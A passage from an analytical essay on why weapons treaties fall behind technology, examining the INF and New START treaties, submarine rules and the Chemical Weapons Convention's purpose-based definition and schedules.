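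The United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and left six months later. It wanted to defend itself against missiles from countries such as North Korea, and it went on to build rocket interceptors in Alaska guided by radar, the same technology that the drafters had named in 1972. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list the treaty among agreements that worked for a time until changes in technology or politics undid them. In this case the cause was mostly politics, not lasers or the radar. For thirty years neither side had built a nationwide missile defence, which probably spared both of them from building many more offensive missiles.

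### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each country continued to visit the other until 2001. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal, so both countries could still strike at those ranges.

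In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia had exploited an exception that let a party test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American officials said that Russia had developed a banned weapon through tests that each looked lawful, first over a long distance from a fixed launcher and then over a short distance from a mobile one. Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launch canister to journalists and foreign officers, but they could not determine the missile's range from the canister.

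NATO governments supported the American accusation, and it was probably correct. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, in one case over more than 1,200 kilometres. The treaty's rule was clear, and the governments were disputing the missile's range. If the accusation was correct, Russia broke the treaty, and the case is not an example of a treaty falling behind technology.

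One of Russia's counter-accusations does raise a drafting problem. Russia argued that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile, an unmanned weapon carrier that flies by aerodynamic lift. The American government replied that a drone, unlike a missile, lands and flies again. The drafters in 1987 had not been thinking of armed drones, so the definition may have come to cover more than they intended.

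The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range sixteen days later. It cited Russia's breach of the treaty, but American commanders had also complained for years that China, which was outside the treaty, had many such missiles. Russia announced in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by its pledge not to deploy missiles of this range. The treaty had nonetheless removed a class of missiles from Europe for about thirty years.

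### New START and what has followed

After August 2019, New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the only treaty still limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a rapid expansion. The warhead count was still partly a convention, because each heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

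Verification broke down while these limits were still in force. The Republic reported that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data, but Russia promised to respect the limits. The US State Department found no large-scale activity above them. Based on intelligence alone, it thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times in 2024.

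New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year without verification. President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but after the expiry Fox News quoted him calling the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. He was referring to the growth of China's arsenal. New START's limits applied to the right things for a contest between two states, but their coverage became too narrow when a third began to catch up.

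*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia also said it would stay within the old limits if the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reported that the American government had proposed talks among several nuclear powers. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

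China's position may be shifting slightly. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China still insists on deep American and Russian cuts first, because it has somewhat more than 600 warheads and they have over 5,000 each. But the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement left out this condition. Trump said Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, and that this would be hard for him.

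New START and earlier treaties reduced the danger. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball 2026) credits them with dramatic cuts in both stockpiles since the Cold War. But some of New START's cuts are easy to reverse, because the American and Russian militaries met the warhead limit partly by leaving empty places on their missiles. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead, though about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within many months, and that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both sides filled every place, including those on bombers, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation considers a full expansion highly unlikely, partly because it would be expensive and would leave commanders with less flexibility.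 In October 2026, *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026) argued that the Trump administration would be right to start adding warheads.

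## Why do rules written for one type of weapon fall behind?

The rules on gas shells, contact mines, cruisers and missile launchers each named something that engineers could change, and engineers changed it. One explanation for why these rules fell behind is the drafting, since the text described a particular device and the harm then came from a different one. A rival explanation is that the wording matters less than the weapon's usefulness, because governments ban weapons they think are useless and drop the ban when a weapon turns out to be useful. Better wording would help a great deal if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it would help only with weapons that nobody wants very much.

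### How a definition goes out of date

A drafter who wants to prevent a harm has to describe something other people can recognise, and usually describes the devices that cause the harm at the time. That is why the gas declaration refers to "projectiles" and the mine convention to "contact mines". But the harm has little to do with these features, since gas can asphyxiate people without being fired in a shell, and a mine sinks a ship just as fast when a magnetic sensor sets it off. Once someone finds another way to release the gas or set off the mine, the treaty's wording no longer covers the weapon.

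A description can also cover too much. Russia, for example, argued that armed drones met the 1987 definition of a cruise missile. When a technology has no settled design, drafters have nothing on which to base a description. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, observed that little more than a year after a campaign group's report proposed banning autonomous weapons, more than eighty states met to discuss the idea. Nobody had yet defined autonomy coherently for the purposes of the law of war, and she thought this led people to confuse legal, ethical and political arguments.

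A rule about a type of weapon also changes what is worth building. It makes the listed weapon costly or unavailable, so money and talent move to the nearest substitute. For example, under the naval treaties between the world wars, navies built cruisers right up to the permitted size, and Japan planned a carrier small enough to fall outside the treaty definition.

Weapons that fell outside a treaty's wording were not always designed to evade it. Navies adopted magnetic mines because they were hard to sweep, and the 1907 convention did not legally govern either world war. The German army seems to have chosen gas cylinders mostly for military reasons. The clearest evidence of deliberate evasion comes from the naval treaties, whose limits the parties mostly respected. A government ready to ignore a rule has no reason to pay for a design that complies with it, so a search for loopholes is partly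 a sign that the rule matters to the people searching.

Drafters sometimes define a banned weapon partly by its purpose so that the rule spares ordinary weapons. A manufacturer can then escape the ban by adding a second function, as the "sole object" test for gas shells allowed, and this is usually cheap. The government that owns the weapon is also the first to say what it is for, and other governments can seldom prove otherwise.

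States have even read a purpose test into a rule that did not contain one. The 1868 declaration on exploding bullets bans those that weigh less than 400 grammes and does not mention the target. Watts describes a later dispute over 12.7-millimetre exploding rounds, which are clearly under that limit. Several states had developed them to pierce lightly armoured vehicles and injure the people inside, and decided that the declaration did not apply because the rounds were meant for vehicles. The ICRC holds that customary law forbids firing exploding bullets at people. The American government rejects that view and appears to accept a ban only on projectiles designed to explode inside the human body. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of expanding bullets as a war crime but does not list exploding ones.

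The parties to a treaty can close a gap in its rules only by agreement, and the state that gains most from the gap is usually one of them. Under the 1980 convention that contains the laser protocol, a new protocol needs consensus among the parties, so a single government can block it. Clauses that plan for new technology have not solved this problem. The review clause in the mine convention and Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty both committed governments to talks rather than to a particular result, which would have been much harder to promise.

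States blocked changes of this kind well before the Hague conferences. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of whether law could restrain bombing, gives two examples, and in neither did the government object that the text was unclear. In 1856 the United States refused to help abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. It had a small navy and counted on privateers as a reserve, so it would agree only if all private property at sea became immune from capture. In 1874 Britain refused to go on with draft rules on irregular troops because they would have favoured the continental powers, which had conscript armies.

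### A simple model of the delay

Suppose some capability of a weapon doubles every *d* months. Suppose also that the parties need *L* months to revise their rule, counted from the day the old text last fitted the technology to the day the new text binds them. In that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d).

Two invented cases show how much the ratio of *L* to *d* matters. In both, a revision takes 60 months. If the capability doubles every 120 months, the exponent is one half, so the capability grows by a factor of about 1.4 before the rule changes, and a treaty could probably remain effective despite that growth. If the capability doubles every 6 months, the exponent is 10, and the capability grows by a factor of 1,024.

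Halving the revision time reduces the growth factor to its square root. If a revision takes 30 months instead of 60, the slow technology grows by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.4, while the fast one grows 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold. Quicker procedures therefore help far more with fast technologies, though they may still not be enough. To keep growth below one doubling, the parties would have to finish the revision in less than the doubling time *d*, which is six months for the fast technology.

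Drafters can also leave a margin by setting the limit well below the level they fear. If the dangerous level is *m* times the limit, the margin lasts d × log₂(m) months, where d is the doubling time in months. A 16-fold margin lasts four doublings, or forty years in the slow case (ten years per doubling) and two years in the fast case (six months per doubling).

The five-year revision is hypothetical, but five years is not a pessimistic figure. The declaration covering dum-dum bullets came about two years after the first ones appeared. States took ten years after the gas attack at Ypres to agree on the Geneva Protocol. A treaty capping warheads came nineteen years after SALT I froze the number of launchers.

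The model treats technical change as smooth growth along one scale, but the magnetic mine differed in kind from the contact mine. It also measures capability rather than harm. Gas became more plentiful and more toxic during the First World War, but masks improved too. Finally, the model treats *L* as fixed, although it depends on how the technology develops. The more useful a new weapon becomes, the longer its owners will resist a revision, though a shocking attack may speed up agreement. If one owner never agrees, *L* has no upper limit.

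The model's most important assumption is that governments would obey an updated rule. If they would break it as readily as the old one, cutting the revision time to zero would make no difference.

### Two ways for technology to undo a treaty

Technical progress can produce a weapon that a treaty does not describe. It can also make a banned weapon more attractive, so that governments no longer want the treaty even though it still describes the weapon accurately.

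Scharre and Lamberth summarise eight factors that Crootof thinks influence whether a weapons ban succeeds. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and less likely to if the weapon has proved useful or does something no other weapon can. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if the public objects to the weapon, and if enough states join, including those that matter most. The eighth factor is an earlier treaty on the same weapon, which makes later control easier unless technical developments have since raised the weapon's military utility. On her account, then, a treaty can become obsolete even if nothing is wrong with its definition.

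The Lieber Institute's *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* describes the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons as a radical solution that "soon faded away due to rapid technological developments". The ban's wording still covered aircraft, but these developments changed what the leading air powers wanted.

### Royse's inverse rule

Royse gave the bluntest version of the usefulness explanation. After reviewing the proceedings of both Hague conferences, he concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The delegates kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes, and condemned expanding bullets and the dropping of bombs from free balloons. His best example is exploding bullets. States banned them before any army had used them in war, then drafted an exception for air combat after they proved effective there.

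Royse thought the conferences had succeeded where states' interests did not clash, as with rules on caring for the wounded, which helped every army and put none at a disadvantage. Law within a country can limit one group's interests to protect another's because the state stands above both. States at war have no such authority above them, so Royse expected them to give up only what they could spare. He wrote that civilians in London had been safe from bombardment before 1914 only because no gun could reach them from the continent. In 1928 he predicted that air forces would try to win wars by terrorising the enemy's population, and they did so in the Second World War.

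His rule has weaknesses, some of which he recognised. He denied that the Hague record proved any constant principle, and the words "more or less" allow many exceptions. The banned weapons were also probably not as useless as he says. He calls the expanding bullet ineffective, but the British army had adopted it because its ordinary bullet often failed to stop an attacker.

Royse also claimed that in modern times no state had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The Washington treaty of 1922 counts against this claim, since it limited battleships, which most admirals then considered the most powerful weapons afloat. Captain J. O. Fisher of the United States Navy addressed this in his introduction to Royse's book, arguing that limits on warships increase the relative sea power of whichever country has the largest merchant fleet, because it can put guns on merchant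 ships. This may explain why some governments liked the treaty, but it does not show that battleships were ineffective. The INF Treaty counts against the claim even more, since the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles under it as the United States did. A defender of Royse can always reply that both governments must have gained something or they would not have signed, but that makes the claim true by definition, so it no longer predicts anything.

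### Watts's six qualities

Watts considers a much longer list of weapons and calls some "regulation-tolerant" and others "regulation-resistant". He identifies six qualities that affect which group a weapon falls into.

| Quality | Easier to regulate | Harder to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Little or doubtful military advantage | Reaches targets that nothing else can, or may win the war |
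| Novelty | No resemblance to familiar weapons (with exceptions) | An improved version of a familiar weapon |
| Deployment | Armies do not yet rely on it | Armies own it in large numbers |
| Medical compatibility | Wounds that ordinary field surgery cannot treat | Wounds that field hospitals treat routinely |
| Disruptiveness | Little effect on the balance of power | Threatens the position of the leading states |
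| Notoriety | Widespread public revulsion | Little public attention |

He considers effectiveness the most important factor, and his idea of access makes it more precise than Royse's version. States find it especially hard to give up a weapon that reaches an enemy they couldn't reach before. This would explain why they have resisted limits on aircraft and submarines, which carry other weapons to their targets. It also helps to explain why states have banned gas completely, while incendiary weapons remain lawful against soldiers. Both can reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers, and both cause terrible injuries. But gas acts slowly and may blow back over the army that released it, while a flamethrower is portable and works at once.

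According to Watts, the states that propose bans on disruptive weapons are often the strongest ones, because they have the most to lose. He finds that few, if any, of these efforts have succeeded, because weaker states want the weapons for the same reason that strong ones fear them.

The scheme does not predict outcomes very precisely. A weapon's novelty doesn't settle whether states will accept limits on it, since they were willing to restrict bombing and chemical weapons early on but resisted doing so for submarines and nuclear weapons. Most states banned antipersonnel landmines after a long public campaign, even though the mines were effective and existed in enormous numbers. Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may outweigh all six qualities. He also doesn't say how much weight each quality should get, so a reader who already knows the outcome can nearly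 always find one that explains it.

None of the six items in Watts's scheme concerns the text of the rule, because he set out to study the weapons themselves. His scheme therefore cannot show how much a rule's wording matters.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth built on Watts and Crootof and gave more weight to a treaty's text. They argue that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilising governments think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can comply with it, whether states can check each other's compliance, and how many states have to agree.

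Scharre and Lamberth accept that military value matters most. They point out that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that own them have kept them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Still, they think other factors matter. Chemical weapons are useful too, since even a threat of gas forces the enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and make shooting less accurate. If usefulness alone decided the matter, many more armies would use chemical weapons. They attribute the restraint to the suffering that gas causes and the fear that an enemy would reply in kind.

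Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other and that one-sided restraint was rare. A rule can therefore collapse even when neither government has decided to abandon it. In the summer of 1940, Germany and Britain refrained from bombing each other's cities until German aircraft bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

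Scharre and Lamberth, like Crootof, count a clear, precise ban as an advantage, but a precise definition of a device also lets engineers build something just outside it. None of them fully resolves this tension. "No gas" avoids the problem because everyone can recognise gas, so the rule can be both clear and broad. Where a technology has no such natural boundary, drafters have to accept some vagueness or some risk that the rule will soon be out of date.

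### Telling military from civilian uses

States sometimes fail to agree on limits that both sides would welcome, and a weapon's usefulness does not easily explain why. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look for the answer in the information that inspectors need. They argue that agreement is harder when a technology is hard to *distinguish*, meaning that outsiders cannot easily tell military use from civilian use, or highly *integrated*, meaning that armed forces and industry use it for many different things.

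When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the parties need closer inspections to detect cheating. When the technology is also widely used across military forces and civilian industry, those inspections become more dangerous, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon can learn about many others, or about valuable industrial processes. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", in which any inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much.

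They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons since about 1500. Some technologies changed category over time, so there were 29 cases in all. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States reached an agreement on only one of these, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system. An article in War on the Rocks points out that ordinary politics, including disputes over trade secrets and export controls, also helped defeat attempts to add one. But the technology made the politics harder, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

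Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But states accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants because the field is narrow, and an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft. Navies use warships for almost everything, but a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors.

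Technical change can make a rule easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles but insisted on inspecting missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for weapons and space flights. The Soviet government refused. Over the next few years, missiles moved into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and kept flying from well-known sites. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and the SALT I freeze needed no inspectors.

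Satellites, by contrast, became harder to regulate over time. When states banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, American intelligence was confident that it could spot a violation, so the Outer Space Treaty included no provisions for verifying the ban. By the 1970s, the same spacecraft could approach another country's satellite to either repair or sabotage it. Soviet officials worried that the American Space Shuttle might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The two governments held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the first round had stalled over verification before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ruined relations in December 1979.

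This suggests that a treaty can fall behind even when its definitions still cover the weapon, because compliance becomes harder to check. Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit is still illegal, as it was in 1967, but the other parties may now find it harder to tell whether one is there. Vaynman and Volpe hold other influences constant and do not claim that technology determines the outcome. Their argument applies mainly to limits on possession. A ban on use in war usually needs no inspectors, because the victims can tell which weapon was used.

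### Submarines as a test

The rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships are close to a test of whether bad drafting is the main reason rules fail. If it were, a rule that kept describing its subject accurately should have held.

British hostility to underwater weapons began before the modern submarine. According to Fisher, the American inventor Robert Fulton, under contract to the British government, blew up a brig in October 1805 to demonstrate his designs. Nelson defeated the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar six days later, and official interest soon faded. Earl St Vincent, a former head of the Admiralty, had already called the prime minister a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want".

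At the Washington conference of 1922, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed that no warship should sink a merchant vessel before making the crew and passengers safe. A submarine that could not do this would have to let the ship go. The American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints on submarines and 4,000 in favour of their free use. But delegates could see that the rules were impractical, and France's refusal to ratify kept the treaty from entering into force. The same treaty banned gas, so the dispute over submarines kept that ban from taking effect too.

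Britain tried again at London in 1930, asking for a complete ban on submarines. The United States supported it, but Japan and others opposed it, and the conference settled for Root's rules. When the rest of the London treaty expired in 1936, the part on submarines stayed in force, and a protocol signed that November repeated it and invited other states to join.

Under the 1936 text, a warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", may not sink a merchant ship or leave it unable to sail without first putting everyone on board "in a place of safety". The only exceptions are ships that persistently refuse to stop or that resist a search. The rule does not depend on tonnage, engine or type of torpedo, so it covered a submarine built in 1945 as plainly as one built in 1930. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States had all accepted the rule, which had no general participation clause. Breaches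 were also hard to hide, since a sinking leaves survivors, wreckage or at least a missing ship.

No major naval power kept to the rule in the Second World War. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, whose research Watts relies on, described the departure of at least two of them as "instant and unhesitating". The American government had favoured abolishing submarines in 1930, but its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

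Lamberth and Scharre say the early rules on submarines rested on wrong assumptions about how the technology would evolve. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, as German crews found when they tried to comply in the First World War. This reasonably explains the failure of the law written before 1914, but not the rules of 1930 and 1936, because by then every delegation knew what had happened. Parks thinks these rules were a substitute for the ban Britain had failed to get, and that their real aim was to make submarines useless. He adds that the effort may have been doomed from the start because submarines were so effective.

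The same rule applied to surface warships, which allows a rough comparison. The German pocket battleship *Admiral Graf Spee* sank nine merchant ships in the autumn of 1939 without killing any of their crews. It could stop a ship and take people off because few merchant vessels could threaten it and it had room for prisoners. A submarine had little space and relied mainly on staying unseen for protection.

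Root's rule was feasible, since a submarine captain could always comply by letting the merchant ship go, as the text required. Compliance was impossible only for a navy that meant to keep sinking merchant ships with submarines, and every large navy meant to. In this case, the rule was hard to follow mostly because using submarines this way was militarily valuable.

The rule's wording left it unclear what counted as a merchant ship, a problem that had worried delegates in 1922. During the war, many British merchant ships carried guns, sailed in convoy and reported submarines by radio. The judges at Nuremberg did not hold the German admiral Karl Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that sinking neutral ships without warning had broken the 1936 rule. They did not base his sentence on these breaches, partly because British and American submarines had fought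 in much the same way. The ambiguity explains some of the sinkings, but not those of neutral ships.

### Sorting the cases by cause

In this table, "main" marks the cause whose removal would most probably have changed the outcome, and "part" marks a cause that made the failure easier or worse. "Military value" means that a government wanted something the rule did not allow. "Legal scope" means that the treaty did not bind the states or cover the wars that mattered.

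| Rule and what went wrong | Wording | Military value | Verification | Legal scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868: expanding bullets replaced them | Main | Part | No | Part |
| Gas projectiles, 1899: gas warfare from 1915 | Part | Main | No | Part |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 and 1907: bombing from aircraft | No | Main | No | Part |
| Contact mines, 1907: indiscriminate mining in both world wars | Part | Part | No | Main |
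| German warships, 1919: the pocket battleships | Main | Part | Part | No |
| Warship limits, 1922 and 1930: cruiser race and Japan's exit | Part | Main | Part | No |
| Submarine attacks, 1930 and 1936: unrestricted sinkings | No | Main | No | No |
| Missile launchers, 1972: multiple warheads | Part | Main | Part | No |
| Missile defences, 1972: American withdrawal | No | Main | No | No |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987: the 9M729 and American withdrawal | No | Main | Part | Part |

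Several entries are debatable. Wording is listed as the main cause for the dum-dum bullet because Britain eventually accepted a ban that covered it, even though some British officers still wanted the bullet. That is some evidence that better drafting can work. Similarly, a limit on gun size as well as weight would have ruled out the pocket battleships. Legal scope is listed as the main cause for the mine convention because the treaty would not have applied, whatever its wording on magnetic mines. But a convention that did apply might well have failed as the submarine rules did.

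Military value is the main cause in seven of the ten cases, but that count needs caution because almost any deliberate breach or withdrawal fits the category. It is also hard to measure military value independently of what states did. Watts suggests that states banned chemical weapons partly because the weapons were not very effective, but historians judge that effectiveness partly from how seldom armies have used them since. The balloon case is stronger because there is evidence from before the outcome. Governments with promising aircraft had turned against the ban by 1907, several years before anyone dropped a bomb from an aeroplane.

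The table never lists verification problems as the main cause, but this is probably misleading because it includes only rules that states agreed on. States tend not to sign a limit at all if they cannot check compliance, as the talks on anti-satellite weapons suggest.

The ten cases are also less independent than they look. The First World War wrecked three of the rules, one diplomatic system produced both sets of naval limits, and the same two governments negotiated all three missile agreements. The cases therefore cannot support a statement such as "wording causes a fifth of failures", but one good counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The submarine rules show that accurate wording does not make navies obey a rule they find too burdensome, and the battleship limits show that states will sometimes restrict a weapon they value highly.

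A larger sample of treaties would help only if it recorded what happened after states reached an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe covered a wide range of technologies, but they studied whether states could reach an agreement and what kind of inspections it included. Nobody seems to have recorded, across a similar range, when a new design fell outside each treaty's wording, how long the parties took to respond, and whether states that were still covered had kept to the rule.

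## Can a ban defined by purpose or function keep up?

The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons define a weapon by what its holder means to do with it. They therefore cover agents that nobody had discovered when the treaties were drafted, and have no gap like the one for gas cylinders in 1915. The 1997 landmine ban has a similar effect because it defines a mine by what sets it off. All three definitions have kept up well with technology. But the Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme while it was a party to the biological weapons treaty, Syria used gas while it was a party to the chemical weapons treaty, and five European states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026.

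### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Under Article I, a party may never develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making vaccines.) Article I covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it applies to a toxin made in a laboratory as well as one from a plant. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

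The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 follows the same plan. Article II, as published by the OPCW, treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses (such as industry, farming and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the convention doesn't define "chemical weapons purposes", so any purpose outside the permitted list is forbidden.

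Diplomats reached this formula after a simpler one had failed. At the 1925 Geneva conference on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. Technical experts replied that industry made most of the substances in large quantities for peacetime use (Zanders, 2015, *A Century of Chemical Weapons*). Countries without a chemical industry also feared that an export ban would put them at a serious disadvantage. The conference settled for the Geneva Protocol's ban on use.

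When the League of Nations disarmament conference returned to the problem in 1932, a committee of fourteen states based its definition on harm to living creatures rather than listing substances by their composition. The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) explains that the definition had to include substances "which might be discovered subsequently". The committee also refused to rank gases by how harmful they were, partly because someone would have to keep revising the ranking. A second report that December, the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), pointed out that a list could go out of date if chemists discovered a new poison during ordinary research or found a peaceful use for one already on the list.

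Britain put these ideas into a draft treaty, and on 27 March 1933 the conference unanimously accepted it as the basis for its talks (Hansard, 1933). The revised text, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), banned substances suited only to chemical warfare, apart from small amounts for research and protective experiments. It banned dual-use substances only if a state held them "with intent to use them" as weapons. Germany walked out that October, and the conference broke up in 1934 without a treaty.

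Under the British draft, an accuser would have had to show that a state meant to use a dual-use chemical as a weapon. The later conventions improved on this by forbidding the chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose that fits the type and amount. Including the amount helps because outsiders can sometimes see how much of a chemical a state holds, even though they cannot see its purpose.

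### Classifying a new chemical

Suppose a laboratory discovers a compound next year that stops people breathing. It would be a toxic chemical under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention because of its effect on the body, even though nothing like it existed when the treaty was signed in 1993. Whether it would also be a chemical weapon depends on who holds it, for what purpose and in what quantity.

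| Holder and stock | Classification under Article II |
|---|---|
| A drug company with 200 grams, for research on anaesthetics | Lawful, since the purpose is medical and the amount fits it |
| A defence laboratory with 50 grams, for testing gas masks | Lawful, since the purpose is protective and the amount fits it |
| The same laboratory with three tonnes | A chemical weapon, since mask tests need nothing like that amount |
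| A manufacturer with three tonnes, for a pesticide it sells | Lawful, since the purpose is agricultural and the amount fits its sales |
| An army with empty shells designed to spread the compound | A chemical weapon, even if the army stores the compound elsewhere |

The parties do not have to vote or amend anything to reach these answers, so the definition's revision time in the earlier model of delay is zero. If the convention were only a list, all five stocks would be legal until somebody noticed the compound and the parties agreed to add it.

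The test also covers familiar chemicals that no government would agree to ban. Chlorine, which the German army released at Ypres, is on none of the convention's lists because industry and waterworks need it. OPCW investigators have concluded that Syrian government forces used it as a weapon several times, including at Douma in 2018. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding a common tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench.

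However, the permitted purposes can be vague. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", but does not specify which chemicals the police may use. The parties took until December 2021 to decide by vote, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals which act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. A purpose-based rule can therefore take as long to settle as a rule about a device, though this dispute concerned one exception and did not affect the rest of the ban.

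### The schedules and the Novichok agents

Inspectors can't use a definition that covers everything to decide which factories to visit. In 1932 the League of Nations' experts thought this problem couldn't be solved. They concluded that inspectors would have to supervise practically the whole chemical industry, which would destroy commercial secrecy and still only delay gas warfare.

The chemical convention supplements its ban with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 those with some, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in large quantities. Under Article II, the schedules exist for verification, so they do not limit the ban itself. Inspectors also visit some plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because a government might convert the plants to make weapons.

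Under guidelines reproduced by the OPCW (2019), a chemical may belong in Schedule 1 because it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon, or because it poses a high risk, for example because its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already listed. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a party may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical only to another party, which may not pass it on, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A party may also have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time.

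The convention's schedules did fall behind. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Soviet laboratories had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks. The convention opened for signature a few months later without them in its schedules. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed. Secrecy, some of it deliberate, was part of the reason. Leaked American cables from 2009 show that the US government had told its diplomats not to discuss the subject, probably for fear of spreading knowledge of the agents.

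In March 2018 someone used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia later proposed its own. The parties adopted both proposals in November 2019. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

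The formal procedure took about twenty months, which is quick for a treaty with more than 190 members. But almost 28 years passed between Mirzayanov's disclosure and the new listing, and for most of that time no government proposed anything, so a faster procedure would have saved very little time. Another gap in the list soon appeared. The OPCW found that the nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

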